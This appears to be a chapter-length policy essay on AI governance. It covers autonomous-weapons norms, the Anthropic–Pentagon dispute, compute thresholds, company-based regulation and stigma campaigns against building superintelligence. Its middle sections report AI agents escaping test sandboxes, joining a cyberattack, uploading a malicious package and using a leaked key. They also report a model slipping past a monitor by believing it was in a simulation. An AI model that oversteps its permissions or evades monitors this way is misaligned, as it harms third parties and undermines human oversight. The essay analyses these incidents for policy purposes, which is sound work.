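Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb is that a norm reaches its tipping point once about a third of states accept it. Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons passed that point some time ago, but the remaining governments have been slow to join. A likely reason, given by Rosert and Sauer, is that the first third has to include influential states. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where one government cannot block the rest, 156 states voted in November 2025 for a resolution that looked towards negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it, apparently without embarrassment.

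Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could go ahead without the states that oppose it. Article 8 of the convention lets any member propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. The Mine Ban Treaty began outside the convention for a similar reason, and Rosert and Sauer credit it with changing the conduct even of states that never joined. But Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022, and its neighbours have begun to leave the treaty. A ban that the main makers of autonomous weapons rejected would probably face the same strain sooner, because armies are still learning to use autonomy. They had largely stopped buying mines before the Mine Ban Treaty came under strain.

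There are still signs of a stigma against weapons that attack without human control. Every government that speaks in Geneva, including Russia, claims to favour some kind of human control. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been able to attack without a link to an operator. The maker's chief executive replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button, when he could have advertised the ability instead. His denial is evidence of a stigma, as Iraq's denials that it used gas were, but it is weaker evidence because a firm that sells drones also has commercial reasons to seem reliable.

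### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also limit military use of its technology by refusing to supply it for certain purposes. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The contract excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon began to demand that AI suppliers permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused in February to drop its limits. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' dealings with it.

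Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, and it did not argue that they were shameful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they might prove critical to national defence but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help improve it. Better software would remove this objection. The company's limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

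The Pentagon denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had excluded, but it objected to letting a supplier put the exclusions in writing. This suggests that the government felt some pressure from public opinion, though not enough to limit its options.

The dispute then became a contest over who would bear the stigma. The government had until then mostly reserved the label "supply-chain risk" for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Applying it to Anthropic fits Adler-Nissen's account quite well, because the label linked the company to a suspect class of firms and cost it business. Many people blamed the other side. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and for some days users deleted ChatGPT in protest while Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had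 looked opportunistic, and the company added stricter wording on surveillance. Public anger had less effect on the government, which had less to lose from it.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

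Nearly every developer has that ability, because it trains its models to refuse some requests. If the ruling survives, a company that builds in a limit the Pentagon dislikes may lose far more than one contract. European law, by contrast, now pushes makers of civilian image generators to build in limits. The Pentagon case suggests that a supplier's own limits do little to restrain a government that has other suppliers. American police found other sellers when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped supplying facial recognition, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI.

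### American and Chinese statements on human control

The clearest written commitments concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should maintain control over that decision, and both governments' published accounts of the meeting included this. These are political statements, not treaties, and neither country allows inspectors to check them. Few people would defend letting software launch nuclear missiles, and countries give up little by renouncing it because no army depends on it.

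The written commitments on conventional weapons are looser. A Pentagon directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this need not mean that a person approves each attack. China told the Geneva group in 2022 that it wanted to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition included only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody could stop once they had started. Such a ban would cover hardly any weapons an army would want.

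President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's published account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling reporters the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America did not find that promise in any written statement released after the talks.

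## Risks that use-based restraint does not reach

A government that promises to keep AI under human control has not given up any particular use of it, so it can break the promise without doing anything on a list of forbidden uses. Most other restrictions now in force or under negotiation do name uses, in line with the argument that people can lastingly restrain only narrow uses. Even if that argument is right, restraining those uses may not be enough. Anyone who accepts the argument but thinks such restraint is insufficient has to expect that nothing will lastingly restrain the remaining risks.

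The case against relying on uses has three premises, which are separate from the three in the main argument:

1. Some harms arise while a company trains a model, tests it or runs it internally, before anyone has chosen a use for it.
2. A single general model can serve many banned uses.
3. A system that acts against its users' wishes does not obey a list of uses.

### Accidents in training and testing

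On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on an information-search task. The model was not supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says that frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

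A few stray queries to a chatbot did little harm, but the incident that led to OpenAI's first pause was more serious. In July, thousands of the company's agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced better controls in August, but Kahn infers from the September escape that they were insufficient.

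Anthropic reported similar trouble in October. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

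A month earlier, Anthropic had published a detailed assessment of four incidents in cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

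A defender of use-based restraint could reply that testing is itself a use, and that a hacking exercise is a dangerous one. That is a fair point about Anthropic's tests, which ran without the safeguards on its released models. It is a weaker point about OpenAI's September incident, because searching for information is one of the most harmless tasks a model can be given. Legislators who restrict uses also tend to exempt testing. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

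These incidents are good evidence that a model can do harm before anyone has chosen a use for it, but weaker evidence that such harm could be catastrophic. Engineers can close the gaps that let the models out, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The worry is mainly about future models. In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

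### One model and many banned uses

Someone can turn a general model to a banned purpose with a one-sentence instruction, so if a law forbids only the uses, the authorities have to find each user. When a company changes its model, however, the change affects everyone who uses the model through the company's service.

Bans on particular uses are hard to enforce but can still be useful. Laws against fraud and harassment have the same limits. Police catch some offenders, deter others and miss the rest, and most societies tolerate the result. Such bans work poorly for the few uses where one success would be intolerable, such as designing a pathogen that could start a pandemic, because the authorities would have to stop every attempt.

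The objection is stronger for models that people can download, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in such a model after releasing it can only warn people. Developers can therefore reliably control these models only before release, when they may not know how people will use them.

### Systems that go beyond their instructions

Bans and stigma work on people because people can fear punishment or disgrace, but a program that acts beyond its instructions has no reputation to lose. How much this matters depends on whether the program ignores limits while pursuing an assigned task or pursues some aim of its own.

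Anthropic's assessment found evidence that its models misjudged their situation, but found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite many signs that they were real. Researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make those signs clearer. It mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

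The evidence therefore supports the third premise in a mild form. The models broke into a stranger's computer because doing so helped them finish the job they had been given. This was already illegal, but nobody had asked them to do it, so a rule addressed to users had nobody to deter. A rule could still hold the developer responsible for what its systems do, but it would govern companies and how they build those systems, and the user's purpose would hardly matter.

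### The case for regulating uses

The strongest case for concentrating on uses comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but stayed under human control. They think the usual notion of superintelligence, a machine that outdoes people at nearly everything, is incoherent.

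Their argument depends on distinguishing three stages, which Narayanan laid out in slides for a World Bank conference. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Diffusion is the process in which people adopt the products and adapt their work to them. There is a big gap between models and products, so a model's impressive test result does not show that a product built on it will be useful. On this view, AI affects the world mainly through diffusion, which takes decades because organisations have to change, and the delay gives people time to notice and correct problems.

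Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the risk depends on how and where people deploy AI. Their best example is phishing. A persuasive email may be honest marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and a model asked to write it often lacks the information to distinguish the two, because the difference lies in who sends it and why. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, for example in email filters. On the risk that a system turns against its users, they expect organisations to try it on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so an unreliable system would fail before it could do much damage.

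Narayanan and Kapoor also think that controls on who may build powerful models would make things worse, because they would be hard to enforce as training became cheaper and would concentrate power in a few companies whose failure would affect everybody. They prefer resilience, meaning that societies should become better at absorbing and repairing harm from many sources. They accept some duties on developers, and they support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their essay implies that safety laws against catastrophic harm from very advanced AI would be premature, because legislators would aim them at the wrong targets.

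*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though that would not make it false. An earlier reply by the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), disputes the essay's claim about slow and careful adoption. Many doctors and lawyers consulted chatbots about their work well before any institution had decided this was safe.

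The incidents of 2026 point to a more serious problem. AI may spread slowly through the economy, but it spreads fastest in the companies that build the models, which can use a new model before releasing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly involved in building their successors. Even if hospitals and banks take decades to adopt a model, that delay does not protect against what the model does in its first week at the company that trained it.

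Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the incidents look much like those of a normal technology. Something went wrong, engineers found the gap, and the companies tightened their controls. OpenAI adopted ordinary security measures, including isolation, monitoring and an emergency stop, and the essay recommends measures of this kind. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the incidents prove that catastrophe is near. But these measures govern how companies train and test models, regardless of how the models are later used, so they do not support a policy of restricting only uses.

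Treating AI as a normal technology, like electricity, would still leave room for rules that do not depend on how it is used. The electrical code of 1897 set its rules largely by voltage, whether the current drove a lamp or a loom.

### Models above a compute threshold

The closest thing AI has to a voltage limit is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties apply whatever customers use the model for, whereas most of the Act's prohibitions apply only to particular uses.

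Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the most suitable measure for deciding which general models deserve scrutiny. It correlates with what a model can do, regulators can quantify it, and a company can estimate it before training begins. Outsiders can also verify it, which is hard with most facts about software. Heim and Koessler recommend using it only as a first filter and examining a model more closely before deciding what its developer must do.

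A filter based on training compute can miss models that advance the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and thinks public estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high.

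The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it could cover these models. But California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 used the same threshold. One of the best models in the world could therefore fall outside California's definition.

The gap may be narrower than it appears from the figures, because Kaplan's statement covers only most of the released models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guesses that the strongest ones took more compute. But the problem is likely to grow. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ and no longer exceed the threshold. The same discussion notes that this would weaken proposed treaties that rely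 on monitoring large computing centres, since a secret project would need fewer chips.

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many would be far behind the frontier by then. A threshold that moved with the largest training run to date would catch a steadier number, about 14 to 16 a year in their median forecast, but older models would no longer be scrutinized even though they could still do the same damage.

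Training compute also does not account for the computing power a model uses when it runs. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Two customers using the same model may therefore get quite different capabilities, depending on how much they spend.

Some people at the leading companies want to measure models more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A company would commit not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

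Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive Claude models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings safety problems of its own. Kaplan would combine tests of what finished models can do and whether they can escape monitoring with measures of how much AI contributes to its own development.

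These measures track the danger more closely than compute does, but outsiders can check them only with the company's cooperation. Chemical weapons inspectors likewise find it easier to check for sarin than to judge what someone intends to do with chlorine.

### Companies and behaviours

A rule can also apply to a developer as a company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for rules that cover firms spending a great deal on AI research, for example a billion dollars a year. Banking supervisors similarly oversee a whole bank without waiting to examine each loan. A company's security, staff habits and internal use of models all affect the risk, and a figure for one training run reflects none of them. A firm with efficient algorithms would also remain covered if it spent enough on research.

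SB 53 combines the two approaches. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) described it as a duty on "the largest AI companies", and its heaviest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Rules that only ban particular uses would be unlikely to require this. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

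Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A rule aimed at companies can still fail to cover what goes wrong inside them.

Another weakness of company-based rules is that regulators depend on the company for nearly all their information. Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power, and to let independent evaluators check these figures from inside the company. Because this disclosure is voluntary, the company could stop it. However, a company is an object that anyone can identify, as Premise 1 of the main argument requires, and unlike a training run, it can lose customers, recruits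 and standing.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. It distinguishes limits on how people use AI, such as for mass surveillance, from limits on what AI systems do. Its examples of the second kind include systems that copy or substantially improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them.

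Rules against AI behaviours such as self-replication come closer to the third premise of the objection than any list of uses, because they apply even when no human intends the behaviour. But self-replication is a less clear line than it sounds, because engineers ask agents to copy files every day. A rule would have to depend on whether somebody had authorised the copy, and authorisation can be vague. For example, Opus 4.7 had no permission to attack a real company, but its instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

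The larger difficulty is establishing in advance how a system will behave. Anthropic's tests before the four incidents had not revealed misbehaviour that severe. When the company later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic hesitates to draw firm conclusions because the newer models acted only after their reasoning had correctly described the environment as simulated. One of the company's monitoring systems would have missed the original incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

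OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that limited use by staff revealed failures the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access. So although a regulator can prohibit a behaviour and punish a company whose system engages in it, nobody can yet reliably certify beforehand that a system won't.

### The bills before Congress

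By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. On this account, all three would restrict models and the companies that build them rather than particular uses.

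The two bills differ over when oversight would begin. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval would come before any customer had chosen a use, but too late to prevent incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where most of the trouble occurred in testing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how readily the regulator used its power to block models.

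The SAFE AI Act would intervene most directly in the companies. It would place government evaluators inside them and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though it would not stop development altogether, as some have called for. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face would not have had to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it. But the Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

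## Stigma against building advanced AI

The bills before Congress would regulate the companies that build the most capable models, but people can support the bills without thinking the work is disgraceful. Some campaigners do think it is disgraceful to build systems more capable than people. This kind of stigma falls outside the main argument because it is directed at neither AI as a whole nor a use of AI.

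In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller described how such a stigma might work. AGI here means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Miller expected lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence to turn the public against the field. People would treat AI researchers much as they treat arms dealers, and many researchers would leave for well-paid work in cybersecurity or computer games. Investors who already avoid tobacco and gambling would avoid AI too. Miller thought AI researchers would be especially easy to shame because they are used to admiration, unlike people who study the genetics of behaviour, who have had decades to get used to hostility.

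That comparison also weakens his argument. Behaviour genetics still exists, but disapproval has left the field to people who mind it less. If a stigma worked the same way in AI, the most scrupulous researchers might leave first. One reader of the essay objected that misuse of narrow AI would probably provoke the outrage, while most of the danger lay elsewhere. Europe's ban on nudify apps fits this objection, since the anger behind it was not about superintelligence.

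### The appeals of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls on governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and President Obama's former adviser Susan Rice. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

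The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Opposition to poison gas, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether scientists agree that it is safe. Someone who signed could consistently hope that a company will build superintelligence one day, so the signatories are condemning recklessness, as people condemn drunk driving but not driving. Drunk driving did become disgraceful, though, so setting a condition doesn't rule out stigma.

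Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports the institute's poll of Americans. 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not establish that, because people can want regulation and still want their country to win the race. The answers also do not show that anyone thinks less of the people who build these systems.

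*The MisAnthropic Statement* targets a single company, Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers also object that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

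More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the head of the Authors Guild and Bill McKibben, who had started the campaign to divest from fossil fuels. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. He is unlikely to object to building AI, so the charge the whole coalition shares is hypocrisy. People readily despise hypocrisy, but a company that never mentioned the danger of AI could not be guilty of it. The signatories name only Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety, although the organisers acknowledge that its rivals are in the same race.

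Bengio made a gentler appeal in October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argued that safety teams inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with releasing the next model. But he wrote that he was not judging those who stay, since they have information and resources that outsiders lack. Stigma requires such judgment. His appeal could still contribute to stigma, because respected safety researchers help a company look responsible, and the company loses some of that respectability when they leave.

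Some researchers had already left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In a post that Revkin (2026) reprints in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton 2026), he blamed competition rather than Anthropic in particular, arguing that competition pushes every leading company to neglect safety.

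*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Their position is somewhat like that of smokers who disapprove of smoking. Coxon's explanation was that many of his colleagues had come to see the race as inevitable and were trying to make their part of it as safe as possible.

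### How the companies reply

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the company wants "a race to the top on safety". The idea is that if a careful company succeeds commercially, its rivals will have to compete on safety too. Campaigners who shame Anthropic would then be punishing conduct they should want others to copy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the superintelligence statement, partly agrees. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks the culture is still inadequate. The spokesperson's reply answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of racing, because a company could be the most careful builder even if no one should be building.

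Companies also defend their work as necessary. Bengio reports the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and he reports that each American company believes only it would use the technology morally. He rejects this reasoning because he thinks neither country, nor any of the companies, is ready to build such systems safely. The companies do not deny the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council in September, and Bengio found their speeches very similar to his own.

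Iraq denied using gas, whereas the countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty openly cited national security. The AI companies behave more like those countries. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors bought the shares anyway. The Center for AI Safety alleges that the company even presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. This openness suggests that the company is not yet ashamed to tell investors what it is building.

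### How building compares with gas and blinding lasers

So far, no clear line marks where the activity begins. The statement's organisers define superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but wrote "most cognitive tasks" in their press release. A system might beat everyone at most tasks years before it beat everyone at nearly all of them. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI on their own. Such a ban would at least cover work the companies are doing now, but AI is taking over that work gradually, and nobody has settled how much automation is too much.

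Advanced AI also lacks a visible victim. In September Bengio told the Security Council about AI agents that had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Hugging Face was a real victim, but a company with a breached network moves people less than a child who has stepped on a mine. States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, because people could picture being blind. Extinction is harder to picture, and many people associate it with films. Coxon's phrase about gambling with our lives is more effective than most because it makes the reader the victim.

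Campaigners can build on several older norms. In an interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark compared superintelligence to human cloning, which societies rejected even though it could have made somebody a great deal of money. The comparison fits because people condemn making a human clone whatever its purpose, as they do with gene-edited babies. But few people ever wanted a clone, whereas companies already sell the models that lead towards superintelligence.

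The norm against experimenting on people without their consent may be more useful. The campaign group Ekō, in its petition *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), accuses technology billionaires of treating the world as a laboratory and the public as "test subjects". A company could not fully answer this charge by showing that its system was probably safe, because medical researchers need consent even for low-risk trials. The norm also gives a moral reason to require public support, as the statement does.

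Building advanced AI meets the last criterion, having someone to shame, better than it meets the others. Most AI users can hide what they do, but the few companies that build the most capable systems are too large to work in secret. Their leaders are famous, and they need recruits, investors and the goodwill of governments.

### Prestige and its limits

For now those leaders are held in high regard. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement appeared, in the largest initial public offering in history. Its market value has since fallen considerably, but AI shares were falling generally. The company has more than 5,000 employees, so it can absorb a few resignations. Miller's hope that shame would keep talent out of the field also depends on companies needing people, and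 they will need fewer if AI does more of the research.

Governments treat leadership in AI as vital. The American government titled its 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*. That autumn the chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, set out a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites this roadmap as an example that sceptics use to argue against a moratorium. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz discusses a study which found that prestige drove the United States and the Soviet Union to compete in space, and suggested a parallel with American and Chinese rivalry over AI.

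A technology can carry both prestige and taboo. Countries gained status by building nuclear weapons even as using them first became unthinkable. A taboo only on use would not help with superintelligence, because the people who fear it think that building it is itself the dangerous step.

The main change in 2026 was that people expressed fear more openly. In the days after Coxon resigned, heads of AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Later that month, a group of heads of state jointly called for control of the most capable models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) by urging immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

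In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most capable models already show signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger warning about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay weakens the argument that American companies must race because China will never hold back, though it does not show that China will. Warning that AI is dangerous also does not amount to stigmatizing the people who build it.

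Still, a norm has a better chance if both rivals arrive at it. According to one explanation Hatz recounts, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. On the same account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that self-interest could also lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If that is right, restraint might begin without stigma, as it partly did with gas.

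### A line that nobody can see

A soldier who opens a gas cylinder knows he is using a chemical weapon, but a company that trains a somewhat better AI model cannot be sure what abilities it will have. Tests may miss some of them, and further training or more computing power may add others later. So it may be impossible to tell an ordinary advanced model from a forbidden one until somebody has already built the forbidden one. Shame would then come too late to deter anyone, and if the campaigners are right about the danger, the model might kill everyone.

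In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz discusses a related objection to the superintelligence statement from Dean Ball, who has argued for regulating AI companies as companies. Ball did not see how research could proceed if nobody may build a system until someone has shown it to be safe, and he thought enforcing such a rule worldwide would need a dangerously powerful organisation. Tegmark answered that people rightly opposed child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

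The history supports both of them. In 1833 Britain barred children under nine from most textile mills, four years before England began registering births, so doctors had to judge children's ages by their appearance. The norm survived this vagueness and much cheating. But a mill owner who hired an eight-year-old by mistake could send her home the next day, while a mistake about superintelligence may be impossible to undo.

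When a mistake could do serious harm, people sometimes stay well away from a boundary they cannot locate. Nobody can say exactly how much alcohol makes a driver dangerous, so legislators chose a limit, and many people now drink nothing before driving. People also disagree about when an embryo acquires moral status. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists grow human embryos in the laboratory for no more than 14 days, before a nervous system begins to form. Britain made this limit law in 1990, and scientists in many other countries kept to it. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for about 13 days and then stopped.

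On Mowshowitz's reading of the superintelligence statement, it is wrong to take any step with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, even if the step doesn't produce it. Pachocki proposes that companies not cross successive limits until they can understand and monitor their models, which would turn this standard into something they could check. So the invisible line does not rule out a stigma.

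But AI companies would have to give up much more to stay clear of the line than embryologists did. Before 2016, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for close to 14 days, so the 14-day rule forbade nothing that scientists could do. Once they came close, pressure to relax the rule grew, and in 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers loosened its guidelines. AI companies earn the most money and admiration by being closest to the limit of what anyone can build. Better algorithms also keep moving that limit, so a safety margin that looks large one year may be gone the next.

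It is easier to tell whether a company is trying to build superintelligence than whether a particular model has crossed the line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would forbid its members even to "seek to develop" such a system. Several leading companies say that superintelligence is their goal, and people could condemn that ambition now, before anyone knows which model would achieve it. A company might respond by dropping the word and continuing the research, much as an insurer can rate its customers without calling it social scoring. But it would then have to recruit staff and raise money without promising superintelligence.
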